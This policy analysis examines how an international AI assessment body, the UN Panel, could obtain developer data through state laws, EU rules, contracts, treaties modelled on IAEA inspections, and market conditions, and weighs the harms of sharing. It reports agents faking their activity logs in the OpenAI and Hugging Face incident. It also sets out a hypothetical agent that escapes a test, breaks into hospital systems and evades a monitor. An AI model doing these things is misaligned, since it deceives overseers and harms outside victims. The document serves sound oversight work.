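California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers:

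- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

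Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also report regularly on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Without this requirement, outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly when a company chooses to give them access.

New York's lawmakers revised the RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. The shorter deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident.

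Unlike the other laws, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have independent professionals audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, the state will license organisations to verify AI systems, but no developer has to use one. How useful the Illinois audits are to an international body will depend on how much of each report becomes public.

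The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also override the state laws SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warned that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, which would leave the United States with fewer disclosure laws than it has now.

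### China's filing rules

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials may also ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how staff labelled it. The government publishes a list of the services it has registered.

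These files would probably be of limited use to an international risk assessor, because the assessments concentrate on content that China prohibits, including political content, and the measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require companies to report serious incidents within hours. Those reports might provide better evidence about AI agents that break into other systems, but they too go to the Chinese authorities.

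### What happened when an incident came

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was the first big test of the Californian and European rules. It did not lead to a mandatory report under California's rules. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

That reading is understandable, because nobody died or was injured. The part of the definition that fits the incident most closely covers models that deceive their developer, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But METR published its account on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, so California had to judge the incident before the best public evidence about deception existed. Even with that evidence, officials would have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially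 higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published first and notified the authorities later. In July, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a late report.

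GovAI found a more serious weakness, which is that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a notification or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. If OpenAI had sent the required notice but excluded METR, the Commission would have had to use its own powers to learn more.

GovAI recommended that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. The July incident supports this advice. The broadcaster KQED reported that one of the models involved was a pre-release model, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have covered that model's role in the incident.

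On 22 August, OpenAI asked California lawmakers to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models in training and evaluation, according to the blogger Goryachev, who noted that the company had opposed the current, weaker law before it passed. OpenAI may be sincere, but a company that already monitors its training also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for the same work.

Near-miss reporting could easily produce too many reports to read. The 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include near misses, but found no consensus on the definition. Without a shared definition, the UN Panel could not add European and American figures together. Regulators would have to specify, for example, whether an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails counts as a near miss.

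Developers may also choose not to report near misses if each report could lead to a fine. GovAI suggested testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Under a similar, long-standing arrangement in American aviation, pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. *AI incident reporting*, a review of such systems, attributes much of the scheme's success to its being confidential and non-punitive. An AI version should exclude incidents that a company has concealed, because protecting those would reward delay.

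### Can the regulators keep up?

The AI Office has started to use its powers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with the most powerful models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on other developers' models.

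The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. With the same staffing per study, the EU unit could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else. This should be enough to examine the leading developers in turn, but not to monitor all of them continuously.

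Developers can also slow the work by calling too much of their material secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identified trade secrecy claims as an enforcement problem for the AI Act. The Commission can partly address this once it has opened formal proceedings, by making a company justify each claim, document by document, and supply a version without the secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

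### Could the Commission pass data to the UN Panel?

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers under EU law, and they must delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose. The Commission therefore could not collect extra files just because the UN Panel wanted them, and it may have deleted files it did collect before the Panel begins its next annual report.

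Paragraph 5 of Article 78 allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). The exchange must be necessary and must comply with international and trade agreements. The foreign authority must also have an arrangement with the EU or the member state guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Even then, the Commission does not have to share the information.

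The UN Panel does not qualify under this wording. It isn't a regulator, since it may not prescribe policy, and it does not belong to a third country. It also has no rules on storing confidential material, so it would struggle to show that it could protect such material adequately. The EU and the UN could fix the confidentiality problem by agreement, but the Panel would still not be a foreign regulator.

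Even if several countries signed one confidentiality agreement under paragraph 5, only their regulators could receive the data. A lawyer for the Panel could point out that the paragraph mentions "multilateral" arrangements, but that word describes the agreement, not the recipient.

Paragraph 4 of Article 78 preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders, but only those that exist elsewhere in the law. The Commission could perhaps use it to warn the Panel about a dangerous model, but probably not to send the test files behind the warning.

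The omission of international bodies also looks deliberate. Article 2 of the Act mentions both third countries and international organisations in a passage on police cooperation, so the drafters knew how to include both. Recital 167, the part of the Act's preamble on confidentiality, refers to cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" and does not mention the UN. No court has ruled on the point, but the Commission would be taking a considerable legal risk if it read paragraph 5 to include international bodies.

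The same wording could exclude some national AI institutes. The British and American institutes test models but do not regulate developers, so their status as "regulatory authorities" is doubtful. The EU may therefore have to withhold its most useful evidence from them, even though all three belong to the same international network.

In addition, the July amendments allow the AI Office to use information from the new inspections only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes probably do not include helping a UN body write a global assessment.

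The European Commission, by contrast, can request information from a developer on behalf of the EU's own scientific panel if the panel gives good reasons. It can also appoint panel members as evaluators. In return, members accept legal duties of secrecy, and the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require them to be independent of every AI provider. The four UN Panel members who work mainly for large American technology companies presumably could not meet the independence requirement.

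Article 78 still allows authorities to share information that isn't confidential. The Commission could tell the UN Panel how many serious incidents it had received, what kinds they were and how many involved unreleased models. It could also share findings after removing trade secrets. A developer can still give the Panel its own documents, because Article 78 restricts the authorities, not the developer.

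### Could the American states or China?

The text of California's SB 53, published by the law firm Sidley, exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. It lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies.

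Foreign governments and international bodies are not on that list. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid officials from sending them a report, but no clause authorizes it, and the developer would probably complain.

The UN Panel can expect one thing from California, a yearly report on the incidents that the state's emergency office has reviewed. The office must produce this report starting in January 2027, using anonymised and combined information. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, the office must send it to the legislature and the governor, and such reports are normally public. But if an attack by hundreds of AI agents did not meet the threshold, the first report may contain very little.

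SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, even one that sends no reports to California. If the federal government adopted such a rule, California could lose the information it needs for its yearly report. New York's law is similar enough that the UN Panel would probably be in the same position there.

In China, officials who carry out assessments must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential and may not unlawfully share them. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important" data abroad, and that category is broad enough to discourage a cautious developer from sending any. The public list of registered services contains no test results.

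### What the voluntary agreements allow

The British and American institutes get much of their access by agreement. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. The full terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the institute may pass on. American officials also risk prosecution if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

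The institutes can share some information with each other. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. Secrecy therefore need not prevent cooperation when the developer agrees, though this example involved only two close allies and a few models.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed rules for what the two institutes would share with the wider international network. They would share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default, and decide case by case on test results for models already on sale. They would normally withhold pre-release test results, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, and model weights.

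Like Adan and colleagues, Thurnherr worried that developers might otherwise stop cooperating. The concern is realistic, but these rules would leave the network with good methods and little of the evidence they produce. The UN Panel would probably receive even less, because the network's members, unlike the Panel, are governments with their own secrecy laws.

### What could reach an international body now

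| Who holds the data | What the UN Panel could get today | What would open the rest |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Incident counts, and findings without trade secrets | An amendment adding international organisations to Article 78(5), and a wider permitted use for inspection data |
| California and New York | Published frameworks, and California's anonymised yearly report | Amendments adding international bodies to the permitted recipients |
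| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Whatever becomes public | A rule letting auditors send their findings to named outside bodies |
| Chinese authorities | The list of registered services | Permission to share test results and incident reports abroad |
| British and American institutes | Methods and published results | A clause in each testing agreement, with the developer's consent |
| Developers | Anything they choose to offer | A legal duty to answer the Panel |

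The clause in the testing agreements would be the quickest change, because no parliament has to vote on it. Nine companies have already promised in the Paris Declaration to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. An institute could ask each developer for permission to send the UN Panel a fuller version, with the developer's objections attached. A developer could still refuse, so the Panel should expect to receive more findings from companies with good results than from those with bad ones.

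Amending Article 78 would do more, because the Commission can compel developers to produce the evidence. The last amendments to the AI Act took about eight months from proposal to adoption. Before asking for an amendment, the UN Panel would need rules on secrecy, storage and conflicts of interest that European lawmakers could accept.

American states face an additional obstacle because the US Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government, which has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. If California allowed its officials to send incident reports to the UN, the federal government could challenge the law in court. Lowering the reporting threshold instead would avoid that challenge and let the Panel learn more from the yearly report that California will publish anyway.

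## How could an international body get its own right to the data?

A body with its own right to developer data would not need a regulator's permission to see the data. The UN General Assembly cannot create that right by itself, because the UN Charter mostly limits it to making recommendations. Its power over the UN budget is one of the few exceptions. Companies are not members of the UN, so even a binding resolution would apply to them only through their governments.

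The Security Council has more power, because UN members must carry out its decisions. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. In principle, the Council could also order every state to make developers report dangerous incidents, but the United States can veto any such order. When the Council discussed advanced AI on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

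The Assembly could still help when it reviews the UN Panel's mandate. It could let the Panel send developers formal requests and ask governments to make sure the developers answer. A developer could refuse, but its refusal would be on the record.

A real duty to answer has to come from somewhere else. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who has to comply | What happens if a developer refuses | Time needed | Developers it would miss |
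|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Developers that sign | It owes whatever the contract provides, or nothing if it never signed | 6 to 12 months | The unwilling |
| Relay through national authorities | Developers under a national disclosure law | The national authority can fine it | 1 to 3 years | Those in countries that collect little or won't share |
| Treaty carried out by national law | Member states and the developers under their laws | National penalties apply, and other members can complain if the state does nothing | 3 to 10 years | Those beyond the reach of members' laws |
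| Condition on purchasing or market access | Developers that want those customers | It loses the sales | 1 to 4 years | Those that can do without them |

### Contracts with developers

A contract is the fastest route because no parliament has to vote. The UN Panel is not a separate legal entity, so the UN itself would have to sign. A developer's lawyers would then ask whom the developer could sue after a leak. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from lawsuits, but it also requires the UN to offer another way to settle contract disputes, usually arbitration. The convention also bars seizure of documents the UN holds, so a competitor suing the developer could not get a court to take the Panel's copy.

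An early plan for an AI panel relied entirely on this kind of consent. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a scientific body with stable funding and no regulatory power. It would protect intellectual property so that all major companies felt comfortable giving it detailed information. Its co-authors included Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the proposal presumably reflects what some people in the industry would have accepted. Companies are probably more candid with a body that can't punish them, but a company that willingly shares its test results this year may not want to next year.

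Morse and colleagues proposed involving people from industry in the UN Panel's work. The main committee would have excluded experts with direct ties to companies or governments, but it would have had an industry advisory council. Each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. Such people know which questions to ask, but they can't hand over their employers' files without permission.

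Contracts are voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide are unlikely to sign them. A contract lasting several years would reduce this problem a little, because the developer would commit before it knew what its next tests would show.

### Relay through national authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, gets crash reports from governments, so it doesn't need contracts with airlines. When a country investigates the crash of an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms, it sends the agency a preliminary report, normally within 30 days. For a similar system to work for AI, European and American lawmakers would first have to let their officials share confidential files with an international body.

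An authority that can remove trade secrets from a file before sending it can also remove anything that would embarrass an important national company, and the recipient may not be able to tell which it removed.

An authority also cannot pass on data it never collected. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) described a new American process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities as voluntary and incomplete, and found that China had no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks.

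### What a nuclear inspector may see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best precedent for access by treaty. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the agency to accept safeguards, which are checks that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The agreement requires the state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. The state sends the IAEA an opening inventory and the design of each plant, then regular reports on what has arrived, left or gone missing. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and measure and sample the material themselves. If this doesn't provide enough information, the IAEA can request a special inspection at other locations. If a state doesn't comply, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

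The state has some protection in return. It can object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it in the country without taking a copy away.

The weakness of these agreements was that inspectors mainly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force.

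A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as some research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material. An AI agreement limited to models on sale would repeat the original mistake, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house without declaring it.

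The protocol lets a state ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets. The operator might cover a machine, turn off screens or put documents away before the inspectors enter. But the state must still let them do enough to credibly rule out undeclared nuclear material and activities there. If a cover hides what they came to check, the state has to find another way to satisfy them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules and lets inspectors choose at random which areas to see. Similarly, an AI developer could mask its training methods in a transcript while the inspectors chose which transcripts to read.

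A treaty applies to a private company through national law. In the United States, for example, a 2006 act allows inspections under the protocol with the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear material is scarce and leaves physical traces. The IAEA can treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, but nobody knows an equivalent figure for AI. Someone can also copy a model in a few hours and leave the original intact.

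Computing power is the closest substitute, since inspectors can at least count chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose suggested thresholds for regulating a model range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Any threshold would also need frequent revision as training methods improve.

The IAEA also has a narrower task than the UN Panel. It checks whether a state has diverted or hidden nuclear material, while the Panel studies open questions about a technology that changes every few months. The Panel's purpose is to publish its findings, whereas the IAEA keeps most of what it learns confidential.

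The political bargain behind nuclear inspections may be the hardest part to copy. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. States without nuclear weapons accepted stricter rules, partly in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI treaty with the same exemption would give inspectors full access in countries such as Kenya but very little in the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

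### What kind of treaty?

Scholefield and colleagues wanted a treaty that did much more than support assessment. National AI institutes would test every model above a computing threshold and have access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. An international body might carry out inspections, which could reduce suspicion between states. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

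The UN Panel would do better without the power to pause training runs, because governments that would never let foreigners stop a run might still agree to share findings about it. Scholefield and colleagues also noted that institutes may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on developers in their own country. Other institutes would then have to accept the results, so a common format and a right to ask follow-up questions would be worth negotiating even without inspections.

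A treaty that only requires notification could take effect quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. By the end of October, an IAEA convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force. It requires states to report accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and both the Soviet Union and the United States joined it. Under a similar AI convention, a panel would learn that an incident had happened but couldn't read the logs. The Hugging Face incident also put far less pressure on governments than Chernobyl did.

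### Conditions on buying and selling

Governments that can't agree on a treaty can still set conditions for their own markets. A ministry could buy AI services only from developers that share data with the assessment body. A stricter law could apply the same condition to all sales in the country.

The threat of losing a whole market puts much more pressure on a developer than the threat of losing public contracts. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from public contracts in the participating countries and $2.5 billion from all its customers there. It thinks that sharing data carries a 1% chance of leaking a secret worth $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. It would share the data to keep its access to the whole market, but not to keep the public contracts alone.

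Scholefield and colleagues described a plan that would put similar pressure on governments. An international organisation would certify countries that enforced common AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They also cited research that found that treaties were more effective when they covered trade or finance and included enforcement.

The United States might retaliate, since it has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. A government setting conditions should at least apply them equally to its own developers, which would also make them easier to defend under trade law. But the American government has a reason to compromise, because it needs other countries to be willing to buy American technology. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it prefers to set standards by getting other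 countries to adopt that technology.

Conditions on market access would not cover developers that sell only at home, including some Chinese ones. They could also leave out models that a company uses only internally, unless the duty applied to every model the company trained, not just those it sold.

### What would the agreement contain?

The same basic text could serve as a contract, a treaty annex or a condition of sale. Here is one possible draft, with illustrative figures.

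| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer notifies the body within 3 days of learning that an AI system has entered an outside computer system without permission, evaded monitoring, or caused or nearly caused serious harm. It preserves the records, and the body may ask for them. The body may also make four other requests a year. Each request states the question that the data should answer. |
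| Categories of data | A: dates, counts and summaries. B: test results and logs. C: full transcripts, which reviewers may read only in a secure review environment (a controlled room or computer system from which they can't copy data). The body may not ask for model weights, source code or users' names. |
| Deadline | The developer has 5 days to supply category A, 20 for B and 30 for C. |
| Permitted use | The body may use the data only to assess risk. Its members may not use it in their other jobs. |
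| Onward sharing | The body needs the developer's consent, except to warn authorities of an immediate danger. It tells the developer about any warning the same day. |
| Retention | The body deletes the data a year after it publishes. It keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, which can later prove which version it read. |
| Publication | The developer gets 10 days to correct errors and mark secrets. It can't veto a conclusion, and the report discloses what kind of material it removed. |
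| Disputes | An arbitrator chosen in advance decides within 14 days. The body may announce that there is a dispute. |
| Remedy | A developer that withholds data pays $100,000 a day, up to $10 million, and the body publishes the breach. If the body leaks data, it pays compensation up to an insured limit and removes whoever was responsible. Either side needs a year's notice to leave. |

The notice period may matter more than the fines, because without it a developer could share routine results for years and then cancel the agreement right after its first serious incident.

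### One incident under the agreement

In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI agent leaves a cybersecurity test on 1 March 2027 and enters a hospital's appointment system. Staff notice on 3 March, preserve the records and notify the assessment body on 5 March. On 8 March, the body asks how often the agent has tried to leave its tests and whether the monitoring works.

The summary arrives on 13 March. The developer has run the same test 50,000 times, and on 1 March the agent copied a password that also opens the systems of two other hospitals. The body warns the country's cybersecurity agency the day it receives the summary and tells the developer it has done so.

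The logs arrive on 28 March. But the developer refuses to show the full transcripts, which it says would reveal how it trains its agents. The body goes to the arbitrator the next day. On 12 April, the arbitrator rules that two reviewers may search all the transcripts on the developer's premises, with the training details masked.

The reviewers start a week later. They find 40 other runs in which the agent tried to leave the test and failed, and the developer's monitor had flagged only 10 of them. The developer receives the draft on 3 May and corrects a date. At the developer's request, the body agrees to remove the name of an internal tool.

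The body publishes its findings on 17 May, 11 weeks after the incident. They show that the agent tried to leave in 41 of 50,000 runs, or about one in 1,200, and that the monitor missed three quarters of the failed attempts, but they leave out the training method. The body deletes its copies of the data a year later.

If the developer had ignored the arbitrator, the daily payments would have reached their $10 million limit after 100 days. A large company might well choose to pay that much to keep the transcripts private. A national law could add a much larger fine or a search of the premises, and a company that broke a market condition could lose its customers.

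### What do governments and developers want?

Many more governments support the UN Panel than have endorsed a right to developer data. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The vote only decided who would serve, so it is weak evidence of support for any new power.

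The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel* quotes the US representative as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". In September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

However, the US government does not reject every exchange of information. The Center on International Cooperation described a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. An earlier proposal by logogram, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggests that such a channel could cover incidents such as the theft of model weights or an AI attack on infrastructure in several countries. But the UN Panel would learn nothing from a channel between two governments unless they chose to pass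 the notices on.

China voted for the Panel's members and asked the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. China Daily (2026) reported that on 31 July, China's UN ambassador promised to work through the UN on major questions of AI governance. China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 38 founding members, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

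China could support a larger UN Panel without offering it access to Chinese developers' files. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models.

The European Union welcomed the Panel in February and called independence essential to its legitimacy. At the Security Council in September, France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). European governments are therefore the most likely to make market access conditional on data sharing, though none of these statements proposes this.

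Developing countries mostly want a larger role in AI governance. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the United States had called a vote on the members and asked for international frameworks that fairly include developing countries. In September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of big technology companies and warned against technology without transparency. But Paraguay's vote shows that developing countries do not all agree, and few could put much pressure on a developer by themselves.

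Some developers now ask for more oversight than many governments do. At the Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted states to be able to assess advanced models and verify commitments, and proposed notifications of incidents that matter for global security.

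Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went furthest and suggested mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents did. His company was the victim of the July incident, so it had good reason to want OpenAI's records. Altman and Amodei addressed their requests to governments, but their companies could sign a data-sharing contract without waiting for governments. Offering such a contract would be a good test of how much access they are prepared to give.

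### What if a leading state refused?

A body could still learn a lot about American developers without the US government's help. Many of them sell in the EU, where the European Commission can demand their data, so a change in EU law could give the body access to much of it. The companies could also share data voluntarily, although the US government might pressure them not to or restrict its export.

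An international body could also get data from the victims of an incident. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, that company has its own logs and can share them without the developer's permission. These logs show what the agent did there, but not how the developer trained it or how often it had tried before.

If China refused, the body would have larger gaps in its data, because Chinese developers depend less on Western customers. The body could still download Chinese models with public weights and test them itself, including with the safety filters removed. It would learn more about a model's abilities this way than from most tests of American products that run only on the developer's servers. But this would not cover unreleased models, and China could stop its developers from publishing weights.

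If either government kept inspectors out, the body could use satellite images and electricity data to find large data centres. The IAEA has relied heavily on satellite images of North Korea since its inspectors had to leave in 2009. But a data centre that looks hot and busy in a satellite image could be training a dangerous model or serving millions of harmless chats.

Partial access can still expose a false declaration. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, so the inspectors never learned the full amount of plutonium, but other governments knew the declaration was wrong. Similarly, an AI body might find that a victim's logs contradict a developer's public account.

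The United States is opposed, so a treaty with full inspection rights is unlikely soon. The UN could first negotiate contracts with developers, using the same published text for each, while the EU works on conditions for access to its market that would make refusal expensive. If a country refused, the body's incident tables should show "no data" for it, so that readers don't assume it had no incidents.

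## What harm could the sharing of developer data do?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their data secret. An agreement can deny assessors access to model weights, source code and users' names, but test logs and transcripts can also do damage if the wrong person reads them. The harms differ in which data causes them and how often similar incidents have already occurred.

| Harm | Data most likely to cause it | Who gains | How likely, on the record |
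|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Training methods, compute figures, full transcripts | Rival developers and their governments | Fairly likely over time if many people have access |
| Theft of model weights | The weights, and reports that reveal weak security | Hostile states and criminals | High if copies circulate, much lower if they never leave the developer |
| Spread of dangerous methods | Detailed weapons tests, working attacks on unpatched software | Terrorists, criminals and spies | Rare, but potentially very costly |
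| Exposure of users | Conversations, even without names | Blackmailers, and governments looking for critics | High if a body stores raw conversations |
| Coordination among competitors | Release dates, prices and training plans | Developers, at their customers' expense | Low if data goes only to the assessor |
| Thinner records | Anything that could prove fault | Developers with something to hide | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |

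### Trade secrets and model weights

A leaked training method would be most valuable to a company that could use it immediately. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Ding was an employee, and there seems to be no public case of an outside evaluator leaking a developer's secrets. But very few evaluators have had deep access to developers, so the absence of known leaks is weak evidence that a UN body with 40 members would keep secrets safe.

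Some secrets lose their value quickly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that models with public weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber skills in mid-2026. If rivals will match a model within about six months, its developer loses little when an assessor sees its scores after a year's delay. Sharing a training method that the developer still uses could do it more harm.

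Losing a model's weights does the most harm, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards and distribute copies that nobody can recall. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer leaked a model made by the French developer Mistral. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody had to break into their systems to get them.

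A developer can also put its weights at risk without sharing them. Thurnherr warned that a detailed report of a cyber incident at a developer could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal its models. An assessor would want such a report after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### Why safety information can help build stronger models

To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators have to get the model to show it. Suppose a model completes a difficult laboratory plan in 10% of attempts when simply asked, but in 60% when evaluators give it a search tool and make it check its own work. The assessment body needs the second figure because a determined attacker would also try such methods. But the method would help that attacker, and a rival developer could use it to make its own models better at ordinary science.

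Thurnherr pointed out that even results shared without methods can help a rival or an attacker by directing them towards research that had looked unpromising. An estimate that a model would be good at helping with a particular weapon could also give someone a reason to steal that model. Safety research can be commercially valuable too, because it often makes a model more reliable, which customers will pay for.

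Thurnherr proposed that before a national AI institute shares information with its foreign partners, it ask whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. The institute would withhold the information from the network if the answer to either question is a clear yes, and decide case by case if the answer is unclear.

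The test is sensible, but it judges broad categories, and Thurnherr acknowledged that some evaluation results are much more sensitive than others. A finding that a model failed every pathogen test reveals little, but the transcript of a successful attempt might be very dangerous. The argument also rests on reasoning about what could happen, not on documented leaks of AI test results.

In one documented example from cybersecurity, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools in 2017 that it had taken from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry attack used one of these tools to spread to more than 200,000 computers, disrupting British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

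When an AI agent finds a new software flaw during a test, its log may contain a working attack for which no fix exists. An assessor who only wants to know how often agents find such flaws can wait for the fix before reading the log. But if agents are already using the flaw against other companies, the assessor would need to read the log sooner.

### Users' conversations

Removing names does not reliably hide who wrote something. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study, replacing each name with a number. Within days, *The New York Times* had identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People often tell a chatbot far more than they would type into a search box.

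A blackmailer could use records of users' chats, and so could a government that wants to know which of its citizens ask about protests. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to other countries, so a developer couldn't simply forward its European users' chats to the UN. An assessor studying totals or trends would rarely gain enough from holding raw conversations to justify the risk.

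### Rival states and rival companies

The UN Panel's members come from countries that compete over AI. The members have promised to take no instructions from governments, but one may find it hard to refuse an order from their own government. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence work.

Four members also have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's June 2026 count for the Council on Foreign Relations. An engineer who has read a competitor's logs can't forget them at work, even with the best intentions. Oweke noted that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

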